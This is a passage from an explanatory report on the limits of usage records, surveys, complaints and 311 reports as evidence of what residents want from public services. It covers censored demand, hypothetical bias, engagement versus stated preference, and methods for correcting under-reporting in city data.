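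This idea could let officials ignore anyone by dismissing their answers as adaptive. Some people don't want a bus because they like cycling, and learning to be content with what you have isn't always a mistake. Elster asked whether the person had been free to choose otherwise. Turning down a bus that stops outside your door is fairly good evidence that you don't want it, and much stronger evidence than never asking for one that doesn't exist.

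### Estimating the missing demand

Statisticians can estimate some censored demand using data from times when there was spare capacity. If a bus has empty seats, the number of passengers equals demand at that stop, but if it is full, demand may be higher. Statisticians can use a *Tobit model* to find the distribution of demand that best fits both the exact counts from days with empty seats and the share of days on which the bus filled.

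Suppose a bus with 100 seats fills on 84% of days, and daily demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. In a bell curve, 84% of values are higher than one standard deviation below the average, so average demand is about 120. Average recorded ridership would be only 98.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. With a standard deviation of 60, the estimated average demand for the same bus would be 160. If the bus fills every day, as in District A, there are no days with empty seats to base an estimate on, so an average demand of 200 fits the records as well as one of 400.

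People who can't get a seat may also go elsewhere. If some of A's residents walk to B's buses, B's records will overstate what its own residents want. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for ignoring such transfers and models them directly. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (2023) describes a similar problem with shared scooters, which researchers worked on with city planners in Providence, Rhode Island. A trip starts where the scooter was, which may be several streets from where the rider began looking. The researchers' method models how people choose a scooter. In computational experiments, it estimated demand better than previous methods when scooters were often unavailable. It can't count people who don't have the app, or who stopped looking because there was never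 a scooter nearby.

### Trying the service out

A city can also run a service for a trial period and see who uses it. This is the most direct test for a street that has never had a bus, since it has no usage records to correct.

One trial may not be enough. If the city added 100 seats in District A, they would fill immediately, and the city would learn only that people want at least 200 trips. It would have to keep adding seats until some stayed empty.

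Trials also tend to understate long-run demand. People won't sell a car or take a job across town because of a bus that might disappear in three months, and those who stopped wanting a bus years ago may need time to start wanting one again. Free fares can overstate demand by attracting riders who wouldn't pay the normal price. A city can afford only a few trials, and it will run them in the wrong places if it chooses the locations from existing boardings.

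### Predicting something better

When a system predicts the wrong thing, its designers can change the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, but a good replacement is hard to find. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI, sets three conditions for a measure of need. It must be independent of the quantity the model was trained to predict, clinicians must be able to defend it as tracking need, and it must come from outside the model's data. *RISED* also warns against measures of later use that are affected by the same barriers to access.

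Even a count of chronic conditions has problems. A doctor has to see a patient before recording a diagnosis, so someone who avoids doctors will look healthier than they are. Blood tests are better evidence, but only for people who get tested. Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit can't detect bias in the outcome it uses as its standard. Their audit exposed the problem with spending only because somebody had also recorded illness.

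When a model has no better target than usage, removing information can help it identify who wants a service, even though more information normally improves a prediction. Two residents might have taken the same number of bus trips last year, one from a stop outside her door and the other from a stop a mile's walk away. The first will probably take more trips next year, but the second may well want the bus more, given how far she walked each time. Adding distance to the model helps it predict trips but makes it worse at ranking residents by how much they want the bus.

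*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves a general version of this. Under certain conditions, a model does better without a variable if, after accounting for the model's other information, that variable is related to the proxy in one direction and to the real outcome in the other. In a test on the synthetic health records, a model that still predicted spending, but had no access to past spending or demographics, found more high-need patients than the full model at every programme size. It also selected more Black patients. It is hard to know when to leave a variable out, because a city that can't measure how much people want a bus can't check whether that demand rises or falls with distance. It has to rely on a theory of why people travel.

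Even when the right people are chosen for a service, they may not get it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) returns to the spending algorithm and observes that equal allocation can still produce unequal enrolment, because enrolment depends on contact, trust, language and knowing how to deal with the health system. A patient who doesn't speak English, for example, may never return the nurse's call.

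## How far behaviour and stated preferences diverge

When usage records miss people, a public body can ask them what they want. But people don't always do what they say they would, and they sometimes regret what they did. Economists have studied the first problem since the 1970s by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay when the money is real. Evidence on regret is more recent and comes mostly from social media.

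### What people say they would pay

*Contingent valuation* is a survey method for putting a monetary value on something nobody sells, such as a clean river. Researchers describe a change and how people would pay for it, then ask about their willingness to pay. The most common type of question resembles a vote, such as "Would you support a plan to clean up the river if it added $30 a year to your taxes?" Researchers vary the amount from person to person and estimate the river's value from how quickly support falls as the amount rises.

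Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists expect honest answers to a yes-or-no question about a plan when everyone would have to pay if it went ahead and the survey has some chance of affecting the decision. But a single yes or no reveals little about each person, so the estimates can be imprecise.

In a *choice experiment*, people choose between packages that differ in several ways at once. One bus might come every 10 minutes, stop 10 minutes' walk away and cost $3, while another comes every 20 minutes, stops at the corner and costs $2. The analyst fits a choice formula such as logit to the answers to estimate how much people would pay for a shorter walk. Manski hopes stated-choice studies like this can fill the gaps in choice data.

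*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. The economists John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies in 2001 and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), Murphy, Allen and colleagues re-examined that analysis and assembled a stricter set of data. They kept only comparisons that used the same method to get the hypothetical and actual amounts, because changing the method can itself create a gap. This left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of stated to actual payment was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few extreme results, including a ratio of 25, pulled up the mean. At the median, people who said they would pay $13.50 paid $10.

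Hypothetical bias can change how projects rank as well as inflate their values, because people don't overstate every amount by the same proportion. Murphy and colleagues found that the overstatement grows with the amount. Their model predicts almost no bias when people say $10, a ratio of stated to actual value of 1.5 at $21.50, and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Suppose households say a new park is worth $32.50 to them and a safer road crossing $10, and the park costs twice as much. The park looks like better value, but after correction it is worth $16.25, less than twice the value of the crossing, so the crossing is better value. The ratios come from comparing different studies, so nobody should apply them this mechanically to a single survey.

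The size of the bias also seems to depend on what the survey is about. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2019), found an average overstatement of only 21% across 77 studies of consumer goods. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports a twofold overstatement across 87 contingent valuation studies. List and Gallet had found less bias for private goods than for public ones. That result held when Murphy and colleagues checked the older data, but it appeared in only some models of their own data.

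All of these studies treat actual payment as the true measure of what a good is worth to someone. That is reasonable for a jar of jam, but people can free ride on a public good. Suppose the lamp is worth 40 to the keenest resident on the dark street, and she says so but donates only 15 because she hopes her neighbours will cover the rest. A researcher would record a ratio of 2.7 and treat her accurate statement as exaggerated. Some of the extra "bias" for public goods may be free riding of this kind.

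### What narrows the gap

Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found four things that reduce the bias. One is using a choice experiment. The others are additions to the survey:

- *Cheap talk* warns people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them not to.
- *Consequentiality* stresses that their answers matter.
- *Certainty follow-up* asks how sure they are of their answer. Analysts then usually count an unsure yes as a no.

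People said in surveys that they would pay, on average, almost twice what they were actually willing to pay, according to a university news release by Crane (2018), *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*. Warning respondents about this tendency (cheap talk) reduced the gap by 41%, telling them their answers could affect a real decision (consequentiality) reduced it by 95%, and asking how sure they were of their answers (certainty follow-up) reduced it by 99%.

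More recent experiments are less encouraging. Penn, Jiang and Hu (2025), in *The Efficacy of Seven Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Methods*, compared seven methods, including cheap talk and an oath to answer honestly. Only certainty follow-up, which turns doubtful yeses into noes, eliminated the bias. *Efficacy of hypothetical bias mitigation techniques* (2024) reports a field experiment with battery-recycling containers in the United States and China, in which cheap talk and consequentiality scripts both failed. Certainty follow-up worked but could overcorrect, since it always lowers the estimate and the analyst chooses how much doubt is too much. That cut-off is hard to set without real payments to compare against.

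Researchers also disagree about choice formats. Murphy and colleagues and Penn and Hu found less bias when people choose between options, perhaps because seeing the alternatives reminds them what else they could do with the money. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer a price from people's choices or rankings, overstate that price more than asking outright does. It is probably safest for a city to ask about the same projects in more than one way and check whether their ranking changes.

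### When people do what they wish they hadn't

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. The paper applies this idea to an online platform that wants to make its users happy but sees only their behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading users and not from greed.

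Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user automatically continues to the next item. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
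- W is the value of spending that time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self, which the paper calls *moreishness*.

If the user visits, the expected number of items viewed and the expected net value to the reflective self are:

`items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)`

`net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)`

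The first term in each line covers the items the user still wants. The second covers items viewed on impulse after the reflective self would have stopped, each of which subtracts W and adds nothing. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that the user wants ten items on average. The platform then changes its content:

| Content | Items wanted | Extra items on impulse | Items viewed | Net value |
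|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.86) | 10 | 6 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Session length rises from 10 to 14 in both the second and third rows, but the user is better off in one and worse off in the other. A platform that sees only session length can't tell which has happened. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit abruptly, which will puzzle operators who have watched engagement rise steadily.

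Moreishness isn't always bad in the model, since more gripping content may also be more valuable. Engagement and net value can then rise together for a while before they diverge. The model also suggests that return visits are better evidence of what the user wants than minutes spent are, because the reflective self decides whether to come back tomorrow.

Kleinberg and colleagues define a person's real preferences as those of the reflective self. That is a value judgement, and it isn't always right. Someone who spends an evening watching silly videos and tells a researcher she would rather have read a novel may just be giving the respectable answer.

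### Tweets that people engage with but don't want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well engagement tracked stated preferences on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

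Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

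Most of these differences are small, and engagement was a passable guide to what users said they wanted, except on politics. A company that looked only at time spent would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the political tweets.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A larger pool might have given a better result, since the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from and the algorithm had picked half of them.

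Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced favouritism towards people of the same race or religion. Perhaps, on reflection, people endorse political favouritism but not racial or religious favouritism. If so, asking people what they want will correct some biases but preserve others.

### Paying for everyone to leave

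People can also use a product for good reasons while wishing it didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked how much they would have to pay students to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They later drew an amount at random and offered it only to students whose answers implied they would accept, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

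The researchers then varied what everyone else would do:

| Scenario, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves and others stay | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user leaves and others are also asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part at the university leaves (average among users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part at the university leaves (average including non-users) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

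The first row shows the usual measure of a product's value to its users, and by that measure both platforms do a lot of good. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper on the same research, points out that this measure assumes other people's use stays the same. When the researchers offered to change other people's use too, the average value turned negative. Among users who wanted the platform gone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

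The evidence isn't equally strong for the two platforms. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on it in the scenario where everyone leaves, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%. The first question covered four weeks on one campus and the second a world without the platform, so the answers needn't match, but the exact share of users in the trap is uncertain.

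Unlike the party guest, these students may be making a sensible choice when they join Instagram, because their friends are on it, and further reflection wouldn't change that. The problem comes from everyone's choices combined, so a system can't fix it by working out what each person would choose in a calmer moment.

### From social media to public services

Impulsive use is probably a minor problem for most public services, because people use buses, clinics and tax offices to get something done, much as they use a map on their phone. The students valued Maps for this reason, and only 5% wanted a world without it. But a public body could create the problem if it judged an AI adviser by how long residents spent talking to it.

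Collective traps seem more likely to carry over to public services, because they don't depend on impulse. Suppose most people in a town drive, so buses are infrequent and cycling feels dangerous. Each resident then has good reason to drive, and traffic counts show strong demand for roads, even if most residents would prefer a town with fewer cars. Similarly, parents may leave a local school because other parents are leaving. The experiment included only university students and doesn't show how common such cases are. But a city could use its method to ask residents what they want given how everyone travels now, and what they would want if everyone's habits changed.

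For most services, censored demand is still likely to be the larger problem with behavioural data.

### Past choices against written instructions

Most of this research predates AI systems that can act on a written description of what someone wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared such descriptions with records of choices. In an online experiment, American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times. Then, with their earlier choices still in view and at least a minute to write, they wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Finally, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Their bonus depended on a lottery that either they or the AI had picked, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

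Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers dropped six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text in. For each of the remaining 267, one copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's first 13 choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the later choices:

| What the AI received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
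| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions written by AI from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but modest. Thirteen choices improved on knowing nothing (the first row) by nine points, and the instructions improved on it by six. Two well-chosen questions were enough to match the instructions, but two easy questions, on which nearly everyone agrees, were not. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices did as well as the AI, at 75%.

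Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of writing good instructions. The AI-written instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own, and used words like "expected" and "value" much more often. But the AI wrote them by studying the 13 choices, so they restate the choice data in words. This shows that written instructions can contain the information, but it doesn't show that people could have supplied it by trying harder.

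Results also varied a lot from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People were bad at guessing which worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two AIs to act for them and one was better, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Choices had the largest advantage over instructions among people who showed a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Someone might prefer a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice the preference shouldn't reverse. The experiment gave people four opportunities to reverse their preferences this way. Choices and instructions did about equally well for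 people who never did so, and the advantage of choices was about six points larger for those who did so all four times.

The experiment can't establish that AI should learn from what people do rather than what they say, because it judged accuracy against people's later choices. Suppose a woman writes that she always wants the higher average payout, but in each round she takes a safer, lower-paying lottery five times out of 13. An AI that has learned her pattern could match all 13 of her later choices, while one that follows her instructions would match eight. The scores would be the same whether she had described her preferences badly or had lost her nerve five times in each round.

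Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show Allais's pattern have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. That may be right, but some of these people may be making mistakes they would want to correct. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the standard theory, showed the same pattern when Allais presented him with the choices, but decided on reflection that he had been wrong. An AI trained on his original choices would have repeated the mistake and scored well for it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge more generally that a person's true preferences may be unclear where statements and behaviour diverge, for instance because people give too much weight to the present.

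The two copies of Claude made conflicting predictions in a quarter of cases. When the researchers gave Claude both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in only 49% of its own conflicts. A city that gives a model both signals without saying which takes priority therefore leaves part of that decision to the model's developer.

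### Concern about privacy and willingness to share data

People often say they care about privacy and then hand over personal data for very little, which researchers call the *privacy paradox*. Willems, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox*, looked for it in a public service. They told 1,048 Austrians about a city chatbot app that residents could use to ask about public infrastructure, book appointments and give feedback. One version needed access to the phone's microphone and location. Another also needed the calendar, Wi-Fi details, device ID and call information. The researchers also varied the chatbot's name between CityBot and Anna.

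Neither the name nor the amount of data had a detectable effect on whether people said they would download the app, even among those most worried about privacy. Usefulness mattered far more, with each step up a nine-point scale multiplying the odds of downloading by 2.66.

The evidence is too weak to confirm the paradox, although Willems and colleagues think it does. The study compares a general statement about privacy with a specific statement about an app, and nobody downloaded anything, so it doesn't measure behaviour. The two statements also agreed to some extent, since people with greater privacy concerns were less likely to say yes. The less demanding version of the app already had access to the microphone and location, so anyone who had accepted that may have thought calendar access hardly mattered.

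The study suggests that people judge an app mainly by what it will do for them. If so, a city can't conclude from a large number of downloads that residents are happy with the data the app collects.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people's statements and behaviour can differ without either being wrong, because they answer different questions. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he admitted that he loved his car and hated the bus, yet voted for politicians who promised to tax petrol to pay for public transport. He also asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley as a wilderness and many more would have gone to ski, but nearly all opposed the resort.

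Sagoff's explanation is that people act as consumers when they pursue what they want for themselves, and as citizens when they judge what their community should do. A citizen's judgement can be well or badly argued, and Sagoff thought it was a mistake to price it as if it were just another want.

Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes act from what he called *commitment*, choosing something they believe is right although they expect to be worse off for it. Their choices then don't show what is best for them. Sen later criticised contingent valuation for treating the protection of nature like a private purchase, when the amount a person is willing to contribute may depend on what others will do.

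In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. These answers make little sense as prices, but they are easier to understand if respondents were saying that the deaths were wrong and that they were willing to contribute something.

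Citizens' judgements have a weakness too, because people can express them without giving anything up. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a driver can enjoy voting for a petrol tax without expecting that vote to make them pay more for petrol. People may also change their minds when they discuss an issue with others. And many people vote for whatever suits them personally, so they aren't reliably more public-spirited as citizens than as consumers.

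Economists who study mistakes have mostly asked which choices should count. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule in 2009. Suppose a passenger buys a monthly pass when the ticket machine lists it first and single tickets when it lists those first. Her choices conflict, so the analyst leaves the two unranked. If she picks either of them over a taxi however the machine presents the options, both rank above the taxi. An analyst may discard a choice only with independent evidence that something went wrong, such as the machine displaying the wrong price, and not just because he disapproves of it. The rule may leave many options unranked.

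John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian argued in 2008 that a choice is less likely to reveal what someone really wants if the person made it passively, by accepting a default, or if it was complex, unfamiliar, heavily marketed, or involved costs and benefits at different times. A daily commute has almost none of these features, so it is fairly good evidence of how someone prefers to travel given the available options. Failing to enrol in a benefit often has several, because doing nothing is the default, the form is long and unfamiliar, and the money comes later. An AI system that applied these criteria could avoid the mistake of giving the two records equal weight as evidence of preference.

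Neither proposal resolves Sagoff's case. His drive to work has none of the warning signs, and it doesn't conflict with his vote under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, because the options are different. He chooses between his car and the existing bus when he commutes, but between a town that taxes petrol to improve its buses and one that doesn't when he votes. As Manski's proof would suggest, his travel records contain no evidence about the choice between towns.

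## Complaints and service requests as data

Complaints can alert a public body to problems that usage records don't contain, such as a branch hanging over a bus stop. Residents of many American cities can report these problems through 311, a non-emergency phone line with an app and website. Chicagoans also use it to request trees. Staff log each report and pass it to the agency responsible. New York's system receives more than 3 million reports a year (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022, *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*). City agencies use such reports to decide which potholes to fix now and which streets to resurface later.

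A problem appears in the records only if somebody notices it and is willing and able to report it. Suppose one district has 100 broken street lamps. People notice half of them and report 40% of those, so the city learns of 20. Another district has 25 broken lamps, and people notice all of them and report 80%. The city again learns of 20, although the first district has four times as many broken lamps.

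More people pass a broken lamp on a busy street, so somebody is likely to notice it sooner. Willingness to report can depend on language, trust in government and whether the last call achieved anything. Even the design of the app matters. Donnelly (2026), in *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, describes typing "sewer backup" into the AI search that New York's 311 app now puts in front of users, and not getting the right answer. This is one man's bad night, but if the search fails more often for some problems than for others, the city will record fewer of them. (AI that drafts complaints for people could have the opposite effect.)

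One way to separate problems from reporting is to predict where problems are likely and compare the predictions with the complaints. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, tried this with heating and hot water in about 140,000 New York apartment buildings. They trained a model to predict violations of the heating rules from features such as a building's age, value and boiler type, and checked which buildings had complaints in the winter of 2016–17. In 13.8% of buildings, the model predicted a violation but nobody had complained. In 5.4%, somebody had complained although the model predicted no violation. Compared with the second group, the first tended to be in areas with lower rents and incomes, higher unemployment and more residents with limited English.

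The 13.8% is probably much too high as an estimate of under-reporting. The model predicted violations in about 24% of the buildings, but the city had issued them to only 5% over the previous three winters. Inspectors also tend to visit buildings where tenants have complained, so the violations used to train the model presumably share some of the bias that the researchers wanted to measure.

### What duplicate reports reveal

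Liu and colleagues found a way to do without an outside measure. They estimate the *reporting rate*, which is how often residents report a problem per unit of time, given that it exists. To do this, they use duplicate reports of the same incident, which many cities already log. The method works like this:

1. A problem begins at a time that nobody records, such as when a branch breaks overnight.
2. From then on, people report it independently of each other, at random moments but at a steady average rate of λ reports a day. The average wait for the first report is 1/λ days, and the probability that nobody has reported the problem after t days is exp(−λt).
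3. The first report proves that the problem exists. The researchers start the clock at that moment and leave the first report out of the count.
4. They count any further reports until the city inspects the problem or works on it, or until a fixed period such as 100 days has passed, whichever comes first.
5. They add up the further reports for all problems of the same type and divide by the total number of days on the clock. The result is the estimate of λ.

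Liu and colleagues leave the first report out of the count because every recorded problem has one, however rarely people in the area report things. Inspectors may come sooner, and so end the count sooner, when a problem has many reports. The paper proves that the estimate still works if the decision to stop counting depends only on the reports received so far. Stopping just before the second report would break the method because the count would then be zero for every problem.

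Suppose a city applies this to 50 fallen branches on busy streets and 50 on quiet ones:

| | Busy streets | Quiet streets |
|---|---|---|
| Further reports | 100 | 40 |
| Total days on the clock | 200 | 400 |
| Reporting rate per day | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average delay before the first report | 2 days | 10 days |
| Share of problems still unreported after 14 days | 0.1% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues prove that if the city threw away duplicate reports, it couldn't distinguish a quiet street with many fallen branches from a busy street with few without further information.

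Few incidents share the same tree condition, level of risk and location, so the researchers fit a regression in which each feature multiplies the reporting rate. For example, residents report hazardous trees about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees, other things being equal.

The method suits problems that strangers come across separately, such as potholes, but not bedbugs in a flat, where the people who might report them probably talk to each other. It would also give misleading results if people didn't report a pothole because they saw on an app that a neighbour already had, since the neighbourhood would then look slow to report.

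In the New York data, many more incidents had no further reports than a steady reporting rate would produce, so the researchers added an allowance covering about two thirds of incidents. They calculated average delays from the reporting rate without this allowance. The delays are therefore more reliable for comparing places than as exact waiting times, although the researchers also checked the method on storm damage, where they knew roughly when it had happened.

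### Which problems and neighbourhoods have higher rates

Liu and colleagues used 223,416 requests about street trees that the public sent to New York's parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020. These are their estimates of the average delay before somebody reports a problem with an average-sized tree:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
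| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition, medium risk | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement, tree in fair condition, low risk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents report dangerous problems much sooner than minor ones, so the reports contain useful information about urgency. But residents of Queens take about twice as long as residents of Manhattan to report each kind of problem. Some smaller areas have reporting rates three times as high as others.

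Reporting rates are higher in New York neighbourhoods that are denser or richer, or where more residents are white or have degrees. The individual associations are modest. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population goes with a reporting rate about 6% higher. Reporting rates also differ widely between Chicago neighbourhoods, but some of the demographic patterns differ from New York's, so a city should probably estimate its own rates before correcting for them.

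Raw counts are a poor substitute for these estimates. Areas with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates. Planners would often be wrong to discount a long list of complaints because they assume the neighbourhood is unusually vocal.

Slow reporting accounts for only part of the delay in repairs. For the most dangerous tree problems, the time from damage to repair was about two days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so encouraging more calls there would have achieved little.

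The city can correct for slow reporting even if residents don't change how they report. Suppose someone reported a hazardous tree in Manhattan yesterday and someone reports a similar one in Queens today. If crews handle reports in the order they arrive, they go to Manhattan first. But if the averages in the table are right, the Manhattan tree became dangerous about 3.2 days ago and the Queens tree about 4.3 days ago, so crews going by the estimated start of the danger would go to Queens first. Liu and colleagues report that the parks department was considering this, along with extra inspections in areas where people report slowly.

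### Floods that nobody reported

Duplicate reports don't show which streets have a problem that nobody has reported. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses reports from neighbouring areas to estimate where floods have gone unreported. If all the neighbouring areas have reported flooding after a storm, an area with no reports has probably flooded too.

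Their model divides New York into 2,221 census tracts, each of which is either flooded or not. A tract is more likely to be flooded if its neighbours are. If it is flooded, somebody reports it with a probability that depends on features of the tract such as population, income and race. The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen. The probability that a tract without a report is flooded is then:

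`P(flooded, given no report) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)`

Here p is the probability of a flood, estimated from the neighbours, and r is the probability that somebody would report a flood if it happened. Suppose p is 60%. If r is 80%, the absence of a report cuts the probability of a flood to 23%. If r is 20%, the probability falls only to 55%, and an inspection may well be worthwhile.

Nobody knows p, r or which neighbouring tracts have flooded, so the software estimates them all together by repeatedly drawing values consistent with the reports. If poorer tracts often have no reports while the tracts around them have many, it estimates a lower reporting probability for poorer tracts that have flooded.

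The researchers tested the model on Hurricane Ida, which hit New York in September 2021. They used reports from roughly the first four hours, by which point 8% of tracts had reported a flood, to predict reports over the following days. Given one tract that later reported a flood and one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking tracts by the share of their neighbours with reports gave 65%, and a standard statistical method for maps gave 63%.

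These gains are small, and a version of the model that assumed the same reporting probability everywhere did just as well. Allowing the probability to vary mainly changed who would get help. If the city had inspected the 100 tracts without reports that this model rated most likely to be flooded, the residents of those tracts would have been closer to the wider population in race and education than residents of the tracts chosen by the other models. Averaged over three storms, the model estimated a reporting probability 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents.

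The test scores predictions of later reports rather than of floods, so a model that predicted reports perfectly would neglect the same people whom the reports leave out. Agostini and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew where the floods were. The full model scored 64%, while the alternatives scored between 50% and 52%. But they generated the simulated floods with the same model, so this mostly shows that the method works if its assumptions are true. An inspection list that matches the population isn't necessarily right either, because floods may hit some groups harder than others.

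The two New York studies also had different results for renters. Liu and colleagues found that people report tree problems faster in areas with more renters, while Agostini and colleagues found fewer flood reports in such areas. Perhaps owners worry more about water near their property, or renters live on busier streets where more people notice the trees. Either way, a city shouldn't assume that a correction estimated for trees will work for floods.

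### New York stops taking requests for trees

Reports of damaged trees concern facts. New York also used to let residents request new trees, and those requests followed a similar social pattern. In *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (Garg, 2025), the computer scientist Nikhil Garg, who worked on both the duplicates method and the flood model, analysed the requests from each ZIP code area between 2015 and 2024. He fitted this formula:

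`requests = −13,720 + 967 × log(population) + 472 × log(median income) − 149 × heat vulnerability`

Garg uses the city's heat vulnerability index, which runs from 1 to 5, as a proxy for the need for shade. Residents of the neighbourhoods that most needed shade asked for less of it. For an area of 45,000 people with a median income of $120,000 and the lowest heat vulnerability, the formula gives about 2,010 requests over the decade. For an area with the same population, a median income of $40,000 and the highest vulnerability, it gives about 900.

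Planting by zone has replaced these requests. It covers the city in cycles, starting with the neighbourhoods most vulnerable to heat. Garg thinks the regression helps explain the change, though he doesn't present it as the city's own reasoning.

The associations with income and heat are both statistically significant (p-values of about 0.02), but the regression is simple and has several limits. The index includes income, so the two effects are hard to separate. It also includes greenery, so an area that requested and received many trees may have a lower score as a result. The regression does not account for how many trees an area already had or how much room there was for more. It covers requests rather than trees planted, so it doesn't show how unequal the planting was.

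It also doesn't show whether residents of poorer areas wanted fewer trees or just asked less often. The city can estimate how slowly people report dangerous branches and correct for the delay, because a dangerous branch is there whether or not anyone calls. It can't make the same correction for trees that people wanted but never requested, so it would have to ask residents, as the volunteer in Chicago did when she knocked on doors.

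A schedule based on heat avoids this problem because it ignores what residents want, but that is also a drawback. Garg would rather keep taking requests while giving decent service to people who don't make them. He fears that other cities will also stop listening to residents if requests keep favouring the better off.

### Cameras in Cleveland and Dallas

Cities can now find some problems without waiting for someone to report them. Cleveland and Dallas use software from City Detect, an Alabama company, to search street-level photographs for things like dumped tyres, long grass and collapsing porches.

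Cleveland mounted two cameras on a city car, one facing each side of the street. By May 2026 the car had covered about 158,000 parcels of land, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*. The city's technology chief estimates that this would once have taken 40 officers six months. Signal Cleveland reported that the previous survey, done by hand in 2022, used $170,000 in grants, and that the software for the year-long pilot costs $70,000. Staff review the photos, and an inspector always visits before the city issues a violation notice.

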